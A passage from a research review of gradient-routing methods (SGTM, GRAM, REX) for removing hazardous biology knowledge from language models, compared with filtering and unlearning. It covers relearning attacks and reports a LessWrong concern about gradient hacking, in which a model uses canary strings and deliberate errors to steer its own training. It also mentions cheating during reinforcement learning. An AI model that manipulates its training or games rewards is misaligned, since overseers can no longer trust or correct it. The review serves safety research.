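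The commenter "the gears to ascension" doubted the first argument. When a model learns from dangerous text, the error signal passes back through the designated weights into earlier layers, which might also pick up the knowledge. The commenter gave about a 63% chance that the model would still learn significantly more than a filtered one. They later added a note saying they had misread the post as proposing experiments that had already been run.

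The worry is still reasonable. SGTM discards every update to the retain parameters from labelled text, including updates in earlier layers, so they can't learn from that text. Unlabelled text can still update them, and leakage measures how much knowledge reaches them this way. In the bilingual model, leakage was 2% or less, at least when the labelling errors were random.

Sanderson, another LessWrong user, objected to the framing. Sanderson expected leading developers to choose mainly on performance, where routing did worse, and saw no relearning tests of routed models to compare with those of filtered models. If labels were nearly complete, Sanderson thought developers would decide on performance and probably choose filtering. Sanderson saw routing's advantage as allowing developers to use it more often, because it works with partial labels.

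That has held up well. SGTM does lower general performance, and in the bilingual sweep with perfect recall, filtering did better than SGTM on English and at least as well on Spanish. Shilov and colleagues have since run the relearning tests, and SGTM did about as well as filtering.

The SGTM paper also shows a problem with the argument that one training run can provide both a full-access model and a restricted one. With the default settings, the Wikipedia model had a biology penalty of 85% even before the researchers zeroed any parameters, so it would hardly have worked as the full-access version. Reserving 256 MLP units per layer, and letting biology text also update the embeddings and the MLP units' output weights, reduced this penalty to 30%. But the penalty after removal was then 88%, less than either filter achieved. A developer who wants both versions from one run therefore has to accept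 weaker removal.

Nardo also proposed that people who write dangerous documents mark them with standard "canary strings", fixed sequences of characters that would tell developers what to route. Another comment on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* raised the concern that a model capable of gradient hacking (manipulating its own training) could tell from the string when its designated part was about to be updated. At other times, it could make deliberate errors so that correcting them would change the rest of the network in a way that served its goals. No experiment with SGTM addresses this. SGTM doesn't need markers in the text, but a model could presumably guess from a document's subject which part would be updated.

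### Filtering individual tokens

Both filters in the SGTM paper remove whole documents, which is no longer the best way to filter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens and short passages instead. Dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a document filter either misses them or throws away a lot of useful text.

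They used medicine as the subject to remove and biology as a neighbouring subject to keep, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text. A small bidirectional classifier flagged medical tokens, which they filtered in two ways. With loss masking, the model still received flagged tokens as context but was not trained to predict them. Removal also replaced those tokens with a placeholder in the model's input.

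At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On Wikipedia, it was 1/20 for the weak filter and about 1/100 for SGTM, but the subjects, data and model sizes differ too much to rank the methods. The 7,000 figure is also rough, because the models covered only about two orders of magnitude in compute and the figure apparently comes from extending a curve well beyond that range.

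The evidence on capability is firmer for filtering than for SGTM. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine, and token filtering caused a slight loss in biology. On ordinary health questions, the token-filtered models gave far fewer correct answers than the unfiltered model. One answer, for example, stated that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The filtered models could still be trained to refuse medical questions. After this training, the token-removal model refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, while the document-filtered model also refused many harmless requests.

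Rathi and Radford found that filtering got much worse when they flipped labels at random. The first few errors did the most damage, which agrees with what Shilov and colleagues saw in the bilingual model. To compensate, Rathi and Radford made the classifier so strict that it removed nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text. Large enough models could still learn the harmless subjects from what was left. The trade-off improved as the models grew, but performance fell across the board, so this approach suits a developer with compute to spare.

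They also studied systematic errors, which the SGTM experiments mostly leave out. They used labels from weak classifiers to train a stronger one, which outperformed the weak ones when classifying tokens but not when classifying documents. A developer with poor labels may therefore be able to improve them before pretraining, which would shrink SGTM's advantage from tolerating errors.

Shilov and colleagues expect filtering to weaken as models grow and learn from fewer examples, but Rathi and Radford found that it became more effective with scale, up to 1.8 billion parameters. The second claim deserves more weight for now because it is a measurement. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse if very capable models pick up a dangerous skill from the few samples that filtering misses, and they name SGTM as one way to cope with weak labels. However, they did not run SGTM, and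 Shilov and colleagues tested it only against document filters, so it is still unknown whether SGTM would beat a good token filter given the same imperfect labels.

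## Relearning the removed knowledge, and larger systems built on the idea

Anyone with a model's weights can try to train a removed subject back in, so a good test of removal is how much retraining that takes. Shilov and colleagues ran this test on their Wikipedia models. Two larger systems from 2026 use removable parameters in new ways. One provides several versions of a model from a single training run, and the other removes knowledge from models that have already been trained.

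### Retraining the removed subject

Shilov and colleagues retrained all the parameters of each model on an even mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. They compared SGTM with the two data filters and with RMU, the unlearning method, which they applied to the unfiltered model.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
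| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM withstands seven times as much retraining as RMU, according to the paper, but only about as much as filtering. It lasted just 25 steps longer than the weak filter, and since every count is a multiple of 25, that difference may be a single measuring interval. Matching filtering is still a good result, because the SGTM model had trained on every biology article, while the filtered models had trained on none of the articles labelled as biology. If SGTM had merely hidden the knowledge, the loss should have recovered much sooner.

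The whole corpus held about 137 million tokens of biology, and an attacker would need about two thirds that much biology text. Compute is much less of an obstacle, because pretraining took 9,689 steps of about the same size and 350 steps is less than 4% of that.

SGTM's model was slightly worse at general text, and a weaker model might relearn more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with partly trained filtered models whose general loss was about the same as SGTM's. SGTM's model then took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model, and its biology loss stayed above the strictly filtered model's for roughly the first 100 steps, so general weakness doesn't explain the result.

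In the same comparison, SGTM's biology loss at first fell faster than the weak filter's, before the two curves merged. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that SGTM removed some of the biology only superficially, though part of the faster fall may reflect SGTM's higher starting point. These early steps would still matter to an attacker who needs only a little of the missing knowledge, and the number of steps to full recovery doesn't capture them.

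Actively suppressing a subject during pretraining may make it harder to relearn than filtering it out of the data does. *DETER* (2026) describes a method of this kind, and its models needed about 1.8 to 3 times as many tokens to relearn the subject as filtered models did. The method slightly raised general loss and required some extra compute. The experiments did not include SGTM.

### A full and a restricted model from one run

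SGTM zeroes the forget parameters only at the end of training, so a developer could keep the version from before that step for vetted users. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that adding a subject by fine-tuning may work less well than including it in pretraining. If so, the full version could be better at virology than a filtered model that learns it later.

With the default settings, the full model is poor at biology even before the biology parameters are removed, probably because labelled biology text could update only 1.7% of the parameters. With looser masking and more parameters reserved for biology, the full model was much better at biology and did about as well as an ordinary model on other subjects, but removing the biology knowledge worked less well.

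### GRAM: a removable module for each subject

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to provide many versions of a model from one run. They published it in July 2026 as a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, with Alex Cloud as the last author. GRAM keeps the ordinary MLP in each layer, which they call the core MLP, and adds a small auxiliary MLP for each dual-use subject. The output of the combined layer is

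$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the core MLP, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when that module is on and 0 when it is off. The type of text in each training batch decides what is on and what learns:

- On general text, the core parameters (the core MLP, attention, embeddings and everything else shared) make the prediction and learn from it. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, one random module is also on and learns too.
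- On text about subject $i$, the core and module $i$ make the prediction together. The module always learns, and the core parameters learn with probability $p_{\text{as}}$.
- On unlabelled text, in the experiment that included it, every module is on and everything learns.

To withhold a subject, the developer switches off or deletes its module.

GRAM treats dual-use text less strictly than SGTM, which never updates the retain parameters on labelled forget data. In GRAM's main experiment, $p_{\text{as}}$ was 0.5, so about half of the labelled dual-use batches also trained the parameters that stay in every version. This helps the full model learn the subject, but some of the knowledge can remain after the module is removed.

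Roland and colleagues measured the results with a compute ratio. They fitted a curve $L_i(s) = A_i(s+s_{0,i})^{-\alpha_i}$ to the loss on subject $i$ of an ordinary model, the baseline, at each training step $s$. Running the curve backwards turns any loss into a number of training steps:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L_i^{-1}(\text{loss of the tested model})}{L_i^{-1}(\text{final loss of the baseline})}$$

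A ratio of 0.6 means the baseline reached the same loss 60% of the way through its training. The ratio plays the same role as one minus SGTM's compute penalty, but the two are not interchangeable, because Shilov and colleagues fitted their curve to finished models of several sizes, while the curve here follows a single model size through training.

The first test used a model of 26 million parameters and two million children's stories, with four story topics as the removable subjects. One rival, LoRA, trains a base model on general text and then adds an adapter for each subject. Another, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens when it sees unwanted text. These are the compute ratios:

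| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even filtering left a ratio of 0.78 on the removed topics, presumably because predicting a story about aliens depends mostly on knowing ordinary English. GRAM should come close to that ratio, but it should not bring the ratio near zero.

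Roland and colleagues tested the looser rule on the same stories. As they raised $p_{\text{as}}$ from 0 to 1, the ratio on kept topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04, but the ratio on removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89.

The main experiment used models of 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM and LoRA both performed close to filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. GRAM produced all five configurations tested from one training run, whereas filtering needed five runs. With its module on, GRAM had a virology ratio of about 0.98, so its full version was far more useful than SGTM's default version.

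To test relearning, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages, about half a million tokens, from each removed subject, making up to 200 passes over them. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering and clearly better than MaxEnt, which had reached a low ratio on the removed subjects but lost most of that gain in retraining. The attack was small, however. In the SGTM test, the model recovered only after training on about 175 times as many tokens of the target subject. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more resources to recover part of the knowledge even from filtered models.

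The modules also work together. GRAM predicted virology text as well with all four on as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four on. LoRA got worse on every subject when all its adapters were on. With four modules, one model provides 16 combinations, which is the saving Nardo had predicted for routing. A developer can also turn a module partly on. As Roland and colleagues scaled one module's output from zero to full strength, performance on its subject rose steadily and general performance stayed flat, which is the gradual control Nardo had wanted.

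GRAM's clearest advantage over LoRA appeared when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid half the labels in a smaller experiment with 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text. After removal, GRAM's general performance was slightly lower than filtering's (0.96 against 0.99), but its ratio on the dual-use subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Absorption would explain GRAM's lower ratio on the dual-use subjects, although they did not test this directly. To get good performance, they also had to shrink each module from about 10% of the ordinary MLP's size to 1.25%. This was probably because the modules were now on for half of all the text, so large ones would have learned a good deal of general knowledge that the model then lost when they were removed.

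When labels are complete, developers have little reason to prefer GRAM to LoRA unless they want to combine subjects. LoRA did about as well in the main experiment and is probably easier to add to an existing training pipeline. The small amount of dual-use text may have favoured LoRA, since adapters can run out of capacity when there is more to learn.

#### The trend with size

Roland and colleagues also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion. They report results for the version that keeps virology and removes the other three subjects. The ratio on removed subjects fell as models grew with filtering, LoRA and GRAM, while general performance stayed near the baseline. They suggest that a small model gets better at specialist text mostly by learning general language, which it can learn from any text, while a large model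 has already learned most of that and depends more on the specialist text itself to improve further.

This trend is encouraging, but each ratio compares a model with a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues note in their blog post on GRAM that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, and absolute ability is what matters to someone seeking help with a weapon.

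Anthropic says that bypassing the protection became relatively harder and took relatively more resources with scale. This is partly due to the test's design, because the attack used half a million tokens at every size while the training data grew about a hundredfold. The results for the two largest sizes also come from only one run each. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology. Roland and colleagues attribute this to changing how they combined gradients from small batches without adjusting another setting to match.

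Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues also don't know what happens when a developer trains a GRAM model to follow instructions. This training could strengthen the separation or weaken it.

### Supplying or working out the missing facts

Shilov and colleagues expect that an SGTM model, like the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, could still use facts supplied in a prompt. They present SGTM as one layer of defence among several.

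Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues also posted their work on LessWrong, where a commenter asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models can keep learning and work out missing knowledge. In the reply's example, a user gives a capable model a huge amount of virology text, and the model derives instructions for a weapon from it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor the prompt and intervene before the model answers. The model also has to process perhaps millions of tokens that a model with the knowledge built in would not need.

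This is a reasonable defence of GRAM for closed models. When the weights are published, nobody monitors the prompt, so the extra cost is the only obstacle left. The reply also leaves out the harder case, in which the model works out the missing knowledge from harmless facts and the prompt contains nothing to flag. How much a model could work out this way probably depends on the subject, since reasoning can replace a programming manual more easily than the results of laboratory experiments. The SGTM and GRAM experiments measured only how well models predict text, so they don't test this.

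### Moving knowledge out of a trained model

SGTM and GRAM have to be in place from the start of pretraining, so they can't be used on existing models. Later work has applied the idea after pretraining. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it to confine cheating during reinforcement learning to removable parameters, even when their monitor missed whole types of cheating. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to stored knowledge with a method called REX.

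REX, developed at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, works on mixture-of-experts models. In these models each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues add eight new experts to every such layer and move hazardous knowledge into them:

1. Find the experts that the router uses more for hazardous text than for general text, copy them as the new experts, and weaken the originals.
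2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text may update only the new experts, and general text only the original ones, with the new experts switched off. Both may update the router.
3. During this training, add penalties that push the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere.
4. Delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to what remains.

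Gradient masking alone is not enough for a finished model because it controls only where new learning goes. During pretraining, it can keep most of the target knowledge out of the retain parameters. A finished model already has that knowledge spread through its original experts and attention layers, and blocking further updates does not erase it. The router may also keep sending hazardous text to the original experts.

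Jin and colleagues tested this on Intern-S2, one of three models they used. Intern-S2 originally scored 83.4% on the WMDP-Bio questions, where guessing gives 25%. With gradient masking alone, the score after deleting the new experts was 68.4%. Switching the new experts off for general text, as SGTM's retain rule would, did not help by itself (70.2%). Adding the router penalties brought the score down to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts hardly changed the score, so the new experts held relevant knowledge. But the final RMU step lowered the score more than the relocation did, from 64.3% to 29.6%.

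The results that Jin and colleagues emphasise most come from a different model, Qwen3.5. They fine-tuned several versions of it on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, without the life-science material, and measured WMDP-Bio before and after:

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU, the best unlearning baseline before fine-tuning | 44.1% | 78.3% |
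| REX, fine-tuned without the new experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts, which were then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The 42.8% result applies to a developer, who can put the new experts back, fine-tune the complete model and delete them again before release, which also removes much of the returning knowledge. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts. The closest test of that case is the version fine-tuned without them, which rose to 63.0%. That is well below RMU's 78.3%, but it is a large rebound for training that did not deliberately include biology. An attacker who trained on biology would presumably recover more.

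REX also reduces general ability somewhat. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the final Qwen3.5 model scored 78.7%, compared with 82.2% for the original after the same fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues found that, on the biology task before fine-tuning, biology and health questions accounted for 57–75% of the MMLU drop, depending on the model, although they make up only 15% of the test.
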